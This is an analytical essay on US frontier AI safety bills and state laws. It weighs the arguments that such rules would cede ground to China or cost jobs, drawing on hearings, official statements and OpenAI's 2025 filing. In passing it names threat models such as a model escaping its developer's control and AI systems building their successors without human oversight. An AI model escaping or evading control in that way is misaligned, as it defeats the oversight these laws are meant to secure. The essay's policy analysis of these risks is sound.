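# The China and jobs arguments against AI safety rules in the United States

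## The rules in dispute and the two arguments against them

An AI safety rule is a legal duty on AI developers meant to prevent severe harm, such as AI help with a biological weapon, a large cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. The duties fall mainly on frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. California and New York have passed such rules. Congress has not, though its members had put forward three substantial proposals by December 2026.

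Opponents of these rules in the United States rely heavily on two arguments. The China argument is that a domestic safety rule would slow American AI relative to Chinese AI and so harm national security. The jobs argument is that a rule would reduce investment in AI and so leave Americans with fewer jobs, especially where companies build data centers, the large computing facilities that train and run AI models. Each argument is a prediction that depends on several causal steps. A step that holds for a strict rule may fail for a mild one, so it helps to know first what the rules contain.

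### What the rules require

The mildest rules require disclosure. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large AI companies to publish documents on how they follow best practices for building safe systems. According to TechBriefly (2025), the law also requires companies to have a channel for reporting severe incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, strengthens protection for employees who report health and safety risks, and lets the state attorney general seek civil penalties from companies that don't comply. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also requires companies to publish a safety plan and to report incidents within 72 hours. Neither law requires companies to get government permission before releasing a model. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the think tank CSIS sees signs of a consensus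 forming around this approach, in which developers write, publish and carry out their own safety frameworks.

SB 53 followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to assess a model's risks and put reasonable safeguards in place before release, and to have outside auditors check their work. It would also have created a state agency, the Board of Frontier Models, and prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Newsom vetoed the bill, though he agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. A year later he praised SB 53 for protecting communities "while also ensuring that the growing AI industry continues to thrive".

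The three federal proposals go further than either state law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations for advanced models, and give the government power to block dangerous ones.

Under the FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, independent verification organizations would evaluate the models, but the bill sets no binding federal safety standards for them. It grew out of a much longer draft, the Great American AI Act, which Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published in June 2026. In July they introduced the core of that draft as H.R. 9925. That version would have required model cards (short public descriptions of a model), risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing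 risk assessments, all scaled to the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, although Trahan says the two are still talking.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This licensing system would be comparable to the one for new medicines, though independent organizations would do the testing under this bill too.

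The SAFE AI Act comes from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before deployment, even if only the company's own staff would use them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Under the bill's most unusual provision, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models, could require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research,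 in which AI systems develop their successors without people.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, although the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately gain emergency power to halt models. If Congress passed it in January 2027, most of its duties would begin in July 2028. Any forecast of how the bill would affect the American position against China therefore has to predict the state of the race at that point, which is hard because the field changes so quickly.

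None of the three proposals is law. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, which its sponsors released on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. The original FRONTIER Act was referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July, and the legislative tracker LegiScan listed it as pending there in *US HB9925* (2026). AI bills in general have moved slowly. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Bills that have not passed when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, so sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, which Democrats will control. Anthropic also circulated its own federal bill to lawmakers in the fall. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER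 Act of Obernolte and Trahan.

Meanwhile the White House has acted without a new statute. *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) reported in September that President Trump remained opposed to regulation. By early December a White House body known as the SI Force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's approval requirement as in effect formalizing what the administration already does. Both arguments therefore depend on how much a bill would add to the state laws and federal practice already in place. A further duty to hire outside auditors may add little cost for a developer that already pays them.

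### Preemption and the three moratoriums

Under the Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. Both are forms of preemption. A federal safety law can be a floor, which sets a minimum that states may exceed, or a ceiling, which replaces state rules, even stricter ones.

The Great American AI Act would have set a three-year ceiling on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Supporters of a national standard want companies to face one set of duties. Representative Scott Peters, a cosponsor of the July bill, contrasted its uniform standards with a "fifty-state patchwork" in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Obernolte. But critics objected to the loss of state protections. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock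 2026) called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but still judged it "net-negative as written" because it would override so much state law. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, said in a report carried by ArcaMax that a national standard should protect people at least as much as it preempts.

The critics have since gained ground. None of the three December proposals would displace stronger state laws, and Jacobs described the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. People often make the patchwork complaint alongside the China argument, because obeying many different laws takes more work than obeying one. On its own, however, the complaint supports a single federal rule and gives no reason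 to prefer having none.

Three quite different policies are called a "moratorium", and one of them is a form of preemption. A state-law moratorium bars states from passing or enforcing AI laws for a set period, even if no federal safety rule replaces them. The House passed a ten-year version in May 2025 as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri recounts in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that supporters had warned the United States would lose the AI race to China without the ban.

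A development pause is a halt or enforced wait in the training or release of more capable models. The best-known request for one, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023, asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. None of the federal proposals imposes a general pause, although CAISI could use the SAFE AI Act's limits on growth to similar effect. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Rep. Whitesides's office presents the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a direct response to the statement. The bill would have CAISI track how far AI systems carry out AI research on their own, but would not pause development.

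A construction pause, such as the one the federal AI Data Center Moratorium Act would impose, stops companies from building new data centers but does not require developers to test models or publish safety plans. A politician who denounces "the moratorium" on AI may therefore be attacking a limit on model training or on construction, while one who supports a moratorium may be trying to stop the states from regulating AI at all.

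### The China argument

The argument has three premises:

1. The rule slows American developers.
2. The slowdown shrinks the American lead over China.
3. The smaller lead harms national security by more than the rule helps it.

The strongest version of the China argument goes roughly like this. Advanced AI has military and intelligence uses, so the country that has a new capability first can exploit it and prepare defenses against it before a rival can. American rules bind American developers, while Chinese developers keep working as an American model is under review. Holding a model back may also delay later ones, because developers use their best models to help build the next. If China then pulled ahead, the United States would have less say over how the world handles AI, including its safety.

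Each premise involves a quantity that could be large or small. In the first, it is compliance delay, which is the time a rule adds before a company can train, use or release a model, excluding time that overlaps with work the company would have done anyway. For example, if an outside test takes 30 days and the developer would have spent 25 of those days on its own final checks, the compliance delay is five days.

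The American lead is the time by which the best American models precede Chinese models of equal capability. A five-day delay does not necessarily shorten that lead by five days. Chinese developers can copy part of American progress through distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. They cannot distill a model that nobody outside the company can use, so releasing an American model later may also delay the Chinese copy. If American negotiators persuaded China to adopt the same rule, it might not shorten the lead at all.

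A little algebra shows how the quantities combine. Let *d* be the compliance delay in days, *k* the days of lead lost for each day of delay, *v* the security value of one day of lead, and *b* the security that the rule itself provides, for instance by preventing a catastrophic misuse of the model. The rule leaves the country less secure only if

*k* × *d* × *v* > *b*

*k* would be close to zero if Chinese progress depended wholly on copying released American models, and about one if Chinese developers worked entirely on their own. It could exceed one if the delay also held up work on the next American model. A speech about how much depends on beating China is evidence only about *v*, not about how long the rule would delay anything, how much of that delay would come off the lead, or what harm the rule would prevent.

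Companies used the same reasoning against regulation before the present dispute. When Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook, testified before the Senate in April 2018, an Associated Press photographer captured his notes. They included an answer in case a senator asked about breaking up the company: American technology companies are a key asset for the country, and a "break up strengthens Chinese companies". The threat to Facebook was antitrust enforcement, which has little in common with a duty to test AI models. The argument may still be right about AI, but companies can raise it against almost any regulation, so its strength in a given case depends on facts about the particular rule.

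The fullest scholarly statement of the China argument comes from one of its critics, Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University. Abiri calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Other scholars have disputed whether there is a race, or whether it has to have a loser. Abiri takes the competition as given and asks whether deregulation would bring the security its supporters expect. For that to happen, three assumptions have to hold.

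The durable lead assumption is that a burst of speed from dropping rules produces a lasting advantage. Abiri replies that AI capabilities spread too quickly for that, pointing to a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Those figures come from a 2025 edition of Stanford's AI Index and are too old to establish how large the gap is now. Even if newer figures confirmed that leads last only a few months, and deregulation therefore brought little lasting advantage, a rule that added a few months of delay could use up the whole lead. Whether a short lead is worth protecting depends on what a country can do with it in that time.

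The low drag assumption, which corresponds to the first premise above, is that removing rules speeds up innovation. Abiri argues that the opposite is often true, since clear rules reduce uncertainty for companies and investors. Much of the supporting research Abiri cites is about environmental regulation, and one review of that research found generally small effects on competitiveness. The comparison with AI is useful but loose, because a carmaker can absorb a few weeks of extra testing in a design cycle that takes years, while a frontier developer may release several models in one year.

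The net strategic benefit assumption is that the security gained from speed outweighs the security lost by giving up the safeguards. This is the comparison in the third premise. Abiri tests the assumption over three periods: a near term in which the main dangers are cyberattacks and mass disinformation, a medium term in which AI could help small groups make biological weapons, and a long term in which developers might build systems they cannot control.

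Abiri argues against a more extreme view than many opponents hold. Someone who believes in the Regulation Sacrifice, as Abiri defines it, thinks every extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could achieve. A legislator who accepts SB 53 but votes against the MONITOR Act need not believe this. They may just think the drawbacks of a licensing system would outweigh its benefits, and an answer has to address that comparison.

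### The jobs argument

The jobs argument has two premises:

1. The rule reduces AI investment in the United States.
2. The lost investment would have created lasting net jobs in the places where it was going.

The best case for the jobs argument is that safety rules could discourage companies from building data centers. A large data center can cost billions of dollars, and a company must commit much of that before the building earns anything. If regulators might block the models meant to run there, or limit how fast they improve, the expected return falls, and a barely profitable project may no longer be worth building. The county that would have hosted it would lose construction wages, some permanent jobs, and tax revenue that could have paid for teachers or road crews, and it may have no other prospect of investment on that scale.

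All of this concerns jobs in building and running AI infrastructure. Whether AI will replace workers elsewhere in the economy is a separate question, which the Great American AI Act addressed by requiring companies to disclose AI-related mass layoffs.

If a company moves a project from Virginia to Ohio, investment falls in one county but not in the country as a whole. A company can avoid a local tax or zoning law by building in another county, but a federal duty to test a model would apply to the developer wherever in the country its computers were. To show that such a duty would reduce national investment, an opponent has to show that the company would build less overall or build abroad.

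The words "lasting" and "net" in the second premise narrow the claim considerably. A project might employ 1,000 construction workers for two years and then 100 people to run the finished building. The construction provides 2,000 job-years (a job-year is one job that lasts one year), but that work ends when the building opens. If 30 of those 100 people leave local employers that do not replace them, the area gains 70 lasting jobs. Restaurants and suppliers may also add jobs, and other businesses may cut them if the project raises the wages or electricity prices they pay. An announcement that the project "creates 1,100 jobs" would be accurate in a sense, but readers could learn little from it about employment in the county five years later.

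### Which premises apply to which rules

Each argument applies more strongly to some proposals than to others. The table shows how each kind of rule could start the chain of effects each argument describes.

| Kind of rule | Example | How it could delay a model | How it could reduce investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published plans and incident reports | SB 53, RAISE Act | Paperwork holds up a release | Compliance costs and fines |
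| Outside testing | FRONTIER Act | Testers finish after the developer is otherwise ready, or the government blocks the model | Testing costs and the risk of a blocked model |
| Approval before release | MONITOR Act | The model waits for a decision, and a refusal stops it | A refusal strands the money spent on the model |
| Limits on capability growth | SAFE AI Act | The limit itself slows development | Developers need less computing power |
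| Construction pause | AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Developers run short of computing power | Companies cannot build |

For disclosure laws, the China argument is weakest at its first step, the claim that the rules would slow American developers. A company can write a safety plan while it trains a model, and it files an incident report after the incident, so compliance might cause almost no delay. If so, the value of the American lead is irrelevant. Supporters of limits on capability growth, by contrast, can hardly deny that a binding limit would slow developers, since that is what they want. They have to argue that the lead would survive, perhaps because China accepted similar limits, or that the added safety would justify whatever lead was lost. Testing and approval rules fall in between, and the strength of the China argument against them depends almost entirely on how long reviews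 take and how often regulators refuse approval.

The jobs argument applies most directly to a construction pause, because a ban on new data centers stops building work. Opponents who use it against a safety rule must also show that a duty on a model's developer would affect whether data centers get built. That is plausible for a strict limit on growth, which could lower demand for computing power, but much less plausible for a law that requires a published plan. Even for a construction pause, the size of the loss depends on how many lasting net jobs the data centers would have brought.

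## The China argument in hearings and official statements

Politicians and executives have cited competition with China as a reason to oppose a halt to AI development, AI laws in individual states, and sometimes any AI rule at all. Each position needs different evidence. Opponents of a halt have to show that the lost time would matter. Opponents of state laws have to show that obeying many of them takes much longer than obeying one federal law. Opponents of every rule have to show that even a requirement to publish a safety plan would help China.

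### The first AI hearings

Witnesses were already raising competition with China when the Senate began to consider AI rules in 2023. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analyzed six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, while Democrats controlled the Senate. Leach classified the 21 witnesses by the interests they represented and grouped passages of testimony by theme. Three ideas kept coming up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and what Leach calls "AI nationalism".

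Leach defines AI nationalism as the belief that American companies are doing necessary work by building technology that promotes the country's culture, values and interests. In Leach's reading, industry witnesses set out the idea and senators took it up. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told senators to weigh national security and the misuse of AI against "preserving the U.S. lead". Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, was concerned that China wanted its AI to reinforce the values of the Chinese Communist Party, and asked how to promote AI that strengthens open societies. This concern is a reason to care which country leads in AI, but it is not evidence that a safety rule would change which country leads.

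Rijul Gupta, the head of Deep Media, instead used China as an example of too much regulation. He contrasted a state-driven Chinese approach to regulation with a market-driven American one, and warned senators against adopting "regulations that China has put in place". This is hard to reconcile with the usual China argument, in which American rules are harmful because Chinese developers carry on without them. If Chinese developers already face heavy rules of their own, an American rule puts American companies at less of a disadvantage.

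Worry about China did not lead these senators to reject regulation either. According to R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), senators and witnesses at the first of the six hearings discussed new federal agencies, licensing and audits. A development pause was less popular. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, said he didn't think a pause would happen, and compared the rush into AI to the Gold Rush. He was predicting what companies would do, not arguing against a pause.

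Leach's study is good evidence that people made the argument and of the words they used, but much weaker evidence of how common the argument was, because Leach gives representative quotations and no counts. Leach does not report having a second person code the passages, so another reader might have sorted them differently. Leach also writes as a critic of the industry who set out to find ways companies shape what legislators believe. In a small inconsistency, Leach describes industry representatives as ten of sixteen participants, but the paper's table lists 21 witnesses.

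### The Senate Commerce hearing of May 2025

Two years later, with Republicans in control, the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on beating China, *Winning the AI Race* (2025). The chairman, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, opened it on May 8 by saying that America "has to beat China in the AI race". His argument for how to do so relied mostly on a comparison with Europe. Cruz said that in the 1990s Congress regulated the internet lightly and banned new internet taxes for ten years, while European governments regulated heavily. He said the American and European economies were about the same size in 1993, and that the American one is now more than 50 percent larger. He added that European Union firms receive only 6 percent of the world's funding for AI startups.

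Besides opposing licensing, Cruz attacked proposals for a testing regime, compared government guidance documents to something out of Orwell, and said the country "cannot allow regulation, even the supposedly benign kind, to choke innovation or adoption". Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, concluded that Cruz now seemed to oppose even measures that others would call light-touch, including earlier bills to set up AI testbeds and a certification system.

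To support such a broad position, Cruz would have needed evidence that even minor rules slow developers down. The European comparison doesn't provide this, because it covers whole economies over thirty years. Cruz also attributed the gap to both technology and shale, so part of the gap has nothing to do with technology policy. The comparison gives some support to the idea that heavy regulation of a whole sector is costly, but nobody could use it to work out how long a particular safety test would delay a particular model, or how close Chinese developers were.

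Cruz asked the witnesses how close China was. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman thought American models were the best in the world but that the lead was "not a huge amount of time". Microsoft president Brad Smith called it a close race that would probably stay close. He thought the main factor in the race would be whose technology the rest of the world adopts, since 78 percent of people live outside the United States and China, and he cited the Chinese company Huawei's success in 5G networks as proof that whoever arrives first is hard to displace. A lead in adoption is different from a lead in capability, because a country could have the better model and still lose customers abroad to a rival that arrived sooner or charged less.

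In the hearing's best-known exchange, Cruz said SB 1047, the California bill, had been "overwhelmingly defeated", although the legislature had passed it and Newsom had vetoed it. He then asked how harmful it would be to create a "heavy handed prior approval" process like the European Union's. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied. He said developers need computing power, algorithms and data, and that if rules cut off any of these, people would switch to better products from elsewhere. His examples were limits on training data and obstacles to building infrastructure and making chips. Smith agreed that preapproval requirements, including those imposed by states, would really slow innovation, but neither he nor Altman estimated by how much.

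Altman was asked about approval before release, so his answer applies to something like the MONITOR Act but has little bearing on a disclosure law like SB 53. A few minutes later Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, said he didn't think anyone on the committee was proposing European-style preapproval, and asked whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said no, adding that some policy was good but that it could easily go too far. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the country needed standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that houses CAISI, the other three witnesses said yes, and Altman answered "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful" (Cantwell, 2025, *Senator Cantwell Q&A*). In later written answers, though, he gave China as a reason for NIST to do more, because China had gained influence over 5G by backing its companies in the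 bodies that write technical standards.

Altman had changed his position since 2023, when he proposed a licensing agency for powerful models to Blumenthal's subcommittee. The R Street Institute attributes this partly to the change of administration. The change makes his testimony weaker evidence for or against licensing, because he gave the senators no new estimate of its cost in 2025.

Jobs came up alongside China several times. Cruz said that AI would create jobs, that light regulation of the internet had created hundreds of thousands of them, and that companies had announced more than $1 trillion of AI projects that year, including a data center in Plano and the $500 billion Stargate project in Abilene, both in his state. He didn't say which rule would put any of this at risk. Smith wrote in his testimony that a national shortage of workers was perhaps the single biggest challenge for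 data center expansion, and that Microsoft estimated the country would need half a million new electricians over the next decade. If builders already can't find enough electricians, a rule that slightly reduced the demand for data centers might not put many electricians out of work.

### Thierer's case for a national policy

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, gave the most developed think-tank version of the argument in two statements to House subcommittees in 2025. In May, he described American developers as squeezed between a "Brussels Effect" of European regulation and a "Sacramento Effect" of state mandates. His reasoning was roughly that AI companies sell the same product nationwide, so the strictest large state in effect sets the rules for everyone, and a founder working in a garage may face hundreds of different definitions, duties and liability threats. In his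 view, this leads to fewer startups and less investment, which undercuts the effort to stay ahead of China. He proposed a "learning period moratorium" on state AI rules, modeled on the 1998 internet tax ban and a 2004 law that kept regulators from hampering commercial human spaceflight.

By September the moratorium had failed, and Thierer (2025) offered Congress a choice between trying again to pass one and adopting a more targeted form of preemption. Under the targeted version, Congress would bar states from regulating frontier developers and their models, and CAISI would oversee the safety of those models, with more authority and funding if necessary. Congress could also consider "light-touch" federal rules, such as transparency requirements or tailored liability. Thierer spoke of an "AI Cold War" and said a patchwork of state laws would amount to the country shooting itself in the foot,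 but he was open to some federal rules. A federal version of SB 53 might well satisfy him if it replaced the state laws.

I think his best point is that state officials lack the classified intelligence that federal officials have, which could matter for some of the worst risks from AI, such as help with weapons. But this is an argument for competent federal oversight, and it would support a fairly strong federal regulator as easily as a weak one.

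There is less evidence about the burden of state laws. Thierer cited more than 1,000 AI-related bills nationwide, including almost 50 pending in California and over 130 in New York. These counts include AI bills of every kind, such as those on child safety and discrimination, and many will never become law. The two states that have passed frontier safety laws both ask for a published safety plan and incident reports, so a developer that has done the work for California has presumably done much of it for New York. Thierer also quoted Democratic governors who disliked having different rules in different states, including Kathy Hochul, who said this was not "a model for inspiring innovation". She signed New York's RAISE Act three months later. Neither statement includes an estimate of how long state laws would delay a model or how large the American lead was.

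The May statement cites jobs as part of the record of light regulation, using a Bureau of Economic Analysis estimate that the digital economy supported 8.9 million jobs in 2022. That figure covers the whole digital economy before the current AI boom, and it cannot show how many of those jobs would have existed under stricter rules.

### The moratorium and later attempts at preemption

Supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws came closest to passing one in the summer of 2025. After the House passed the ten-year version, Speaker Mike Johnson defended it by saying that "50 different states hyper-regulating AI" would have national security implications. In late June, shortly before a Senate vote, Cruz told the Daily Caller News Foundation that any Republican who voted to remove the moratorium would be giving "a massive gift to communist China" and in essence surrendering the race.

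This would be true only if the laws that states were likely to pass slowed American developers enough to cost the country its lead. Cruz offered two examples: SB 1047, which never took effect, and a Colorado law that he said turned AI into "the left's DEI police". The Colorado law deals with discrimination in decisions about people, and Cruz didn't explain how it would delay the training or release of a frontier model.

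Cruz's main opponent was a fellow Republican, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who said the moratorium would undermine her state's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Cruz replied that the moratorium exempted laws of general applicability, and that the ELVIS Act was one. Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, thought the definitions were still too broad to be safe. He opposed the moratorium, though he said he recognized the risk of competition from China.

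On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Republicans held 53 seats, so at least 52 of them voted for what Cruz had called a gift to China. The vote suggests that worry about China wasn't enough, on its own, to persuade Republicans to take power away from their own states. It doesn't show that they thought the China argument was wrong. The ban put no federal standard in place of the state laws, and senators have little reason to go on record in favor of a provision that is clearly going to lose.

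Supporters of a moratorium tried again that autumn. House Republicans considered adding one to the annual defense bill but backed away, Fox News reported. President Trump called for a single federal standard to replace the "patchwork" of state rules, and said that states were endangering investment in AI by overregulating. The White House drafted an executive order that would have withheld some federal money from states with AI regulations and had the Justice Department sue them. Trump signed an order along these lines on December 11, 2025. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so lasting preemption still required an act of Congress. The Great American AI Act of June 2026 revived preemption, but the proposals that followed in December left it out.

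### Conservative and state objections

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that shares the goal of beating China, published *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* (Dorsey, 2025), which argued that Congress should pass federal standards first and only then preempt conflicting state laws. Dorsey reasoned that the race depends on who gets people to use AI, and that the Chinese government can order people to use it while American companies have to persuade them. In China, 83 percent of people see AI products as more beneficial than harmful, compared with 39 percent in the United States. Research by the accounting firm KPMG found that three in four people would be more willing to trust AI systems if there were assurances such as adequate regulation.

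Dorsey's argument reverses the first premise of the China argument, because it implies that a rule could speed up American adoption. Like Smith's testimony, it assumes that adoption decides the race. But the survey evidence isn't strong. People who tell a pollster that regulation would increase their trust may not use AI more after a law passes, and many people already use it without such assurances. Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025 that ChatGPT had more than 500 million weekly users worldwide, when neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act was law. The argument seems most plausible for hospitals, banks and other cautious buyers, who may want somebody to have checked a system before they rely on it.

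In May 2025, legislators from seven states attacked the China argument more directly. Together with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had testified at the first hearing in Leach's study, they answered an article by Thierer and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off* (Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues, 2025) argued that neither country would win the race. American and Chinese companies were building the same kind of model with the same techniques and the same kind of data, so any advantage would be small and short-lived. It also argued that companies worth trillions of dollars would absorb the cost of regulation, and that China had caught up despite having far more national AI regulation than the United States.

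The letter is right that Thierer and Frazier hadn't estimated the cost of the rules they opposed, but it doesn't give an estimate either. Its point about size applies only to the largest companies, while Thierer was mainly concerned about startups. This limitation matters less for frontier safety rules, which fall mainly on the few developers that can afford to train the most capable models. The claim about Chinese regulation seriously weakens the argument that regulation in itself makes a country lose the AI race. It does less to weaken an objection to a particular rule, which depends on whether Chinese developers face a comparable delay before they release a model.

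Gonzalez and colleagues also said that the choice between one federal law and a patchwork of state laws was false. Congress had passed no general AI law, so the alternative to state rules in 2025 was almost no rules.

### Johnson, Bessent and Sacks in 2026

By September 2026 the debate in Washington had moved on to whether AI development itself should slow down, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for. Johnson rejected the idea on September 15, telling reporters that a moratorium on AI development would mean "we will lose our edge to China", with serious consequences for national security. A pause would certainly delay development, so his claim depends on how much of the lead it would use up and whether China would pause too. In 2025 Johnson had made a national security argument against a much milder measure, state regulation of AI.

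In the same remarks, Johnson supported some of what safety rules would require. "I think you need independent auditors", he said, along with transparency from developers, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). He also said companies could regulate themselves, so it isn't clear whether he wanted the law to require audits. Still, his support for audits implies that he didn't think every outside check would give China the lead. He expected Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to make commitments to each other about AI, but he rejected an international agency to regulate it.

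Johnson added that if companies wanted to slow down, they should. This is harder to reconcile with his warning. If every leading American developer delayed by a month, the American lead would shrink by about the same amount whether they chose the delay or a law required it. Voluntary decisions may still be preferable, because a company can change its mind faster than Congress can repeal a law, and if one developer slows down by choice, the others can keep going. But these reasons don't show that a slowdown would be a disaster for national security.

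Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the strongest statements about what was at stake. In June he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to Seth's *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026). At a Breitbart event in September he said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter". Trump directed similar warnings largely at people who wanted to slow AI development or limit data center construction, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026).

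Bessent was describing a world in which China had pulled well ahead, and a rule that shortened American developers' lead of several months by two weeks wouldn't produce that world. His statement therefore doesn't rule out such a rule, although read literally it implies that no safety benefit could justify risking the lead. He also left room for safety measures in his own diplomacy. On September 20 he proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). In early October he criticized AI "alarmism" but conceded that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026).

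By November the two governments had set up a dialogue on what Bessent called "super intelligence". It would let them exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and communicate about serious incidents, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), also from ChinaTechNews.com. Neither side committed to slowing down. Bessent therefore seems to oppose falling behind, and perhaps a pause that only the United States observed, but not testing. If the dialogue led China to test its models as thoroughly as American companies test theirs, an American testing rule would reduce the country's lead by less, but exchanging practices would not oblige either side to test.

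David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar and still an adviser to him, objected to regulation mostly on other grounds. In September he told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wished and to stop asking for anything in return, and he wanted product liability, in which companies pay for the harm their products cause, instead of an approval regime (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Like Johnson, he could accept a slowdown as long as companies chose it. His support for product liability is slightly awkward for an administration that dislikes European regulation, because strict European product liability rules were due to take effect on December 9. It also overlaps with the SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable for some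 of the harm their models do.

In November Amodei published a fuller plan for federal legislation, including a required wait before a much stronger model could help build its successor. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Axios reported in December that Sacks had called it "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was trying to use regulation for its own benefit. That may be a good objection to a plan written by a leading developer, but it doesn't bear on how far ahead of China the United States is. To assess the objection, we would need to know whether the rules would burden Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic, and whether they would make it harder for new companies to compete.

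## The two arguments in company filings

AI companies have also made the two arguments in comments to federal agencies and letters to state officials. A company normally requests something in a filing, so a reader can check whether its claims about China or jobs support the request. Many of the most useful filings date from early 2025, when the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) invited ideas for a national AI Action Plan. The House Science Committee (2026) says the plan, released that July, incorporated feedback from more than 10,000 public comments.

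### OpenAI's submission of March 2025

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, signed the comments the company sent on March 13. Lehane (2025) wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States in AI by 2030, and that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". His evidence was R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had recently released. He thought R1 was at best on par with several American models, but saw it as a sign of how close the competition had become.

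Lehane gave several reasons why China might win. China's authoritarian government can quickly direct data, energy and money into AI, and it can use Belt and Road, its program of building infrastructure abroad, to press other countries into adopting Chinese systems. He also blamed laws in democracies, saying that American states can enforce their AI laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones, and that Chinese developers are unlikely to respect copyright. OpenAI made a request alongside each of these complaints about the law.

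OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government as a way to deal with state laws. Companies that joined would keep officials informed about AI risks, and federal agencies would offer secure sites for testing. In return, the companies would get protection from liability and from state rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI gave SB 1047 as an example of such a rule, although Newsom had vetoed it the year before. The deal would have replaced a legal duty with an optional arrangement. A company could have left it, but would then have faced state law again.

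The point about enforcement is a good one, because California's attorney general can sue OpenAI but has little power over a company in China that gives its model away online. How much this matters depends on how heavy the burden of state rules is, which OpenAI didn't estimate. It cited 781 AI-related bills in the states, a count with the same weakness as Thierer's. DeepSeek's progress doesn't show that the burden is heavy either. No state had a frontier safety law in force when R1 came out, so something else must have narrowed the US lead.

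Elsewhere in the same document, Lehane wrote that the federal security process for cloud software takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months for the commercial equivalent. He also wrote that a facility security clearance can take a year or longer and that transmission lines can take ten years or more. He gave no comparable figure for delays from SB 1047 or any other state safety law, which is surprising because OpenAI knows its own testing schedule better than outsiders do.

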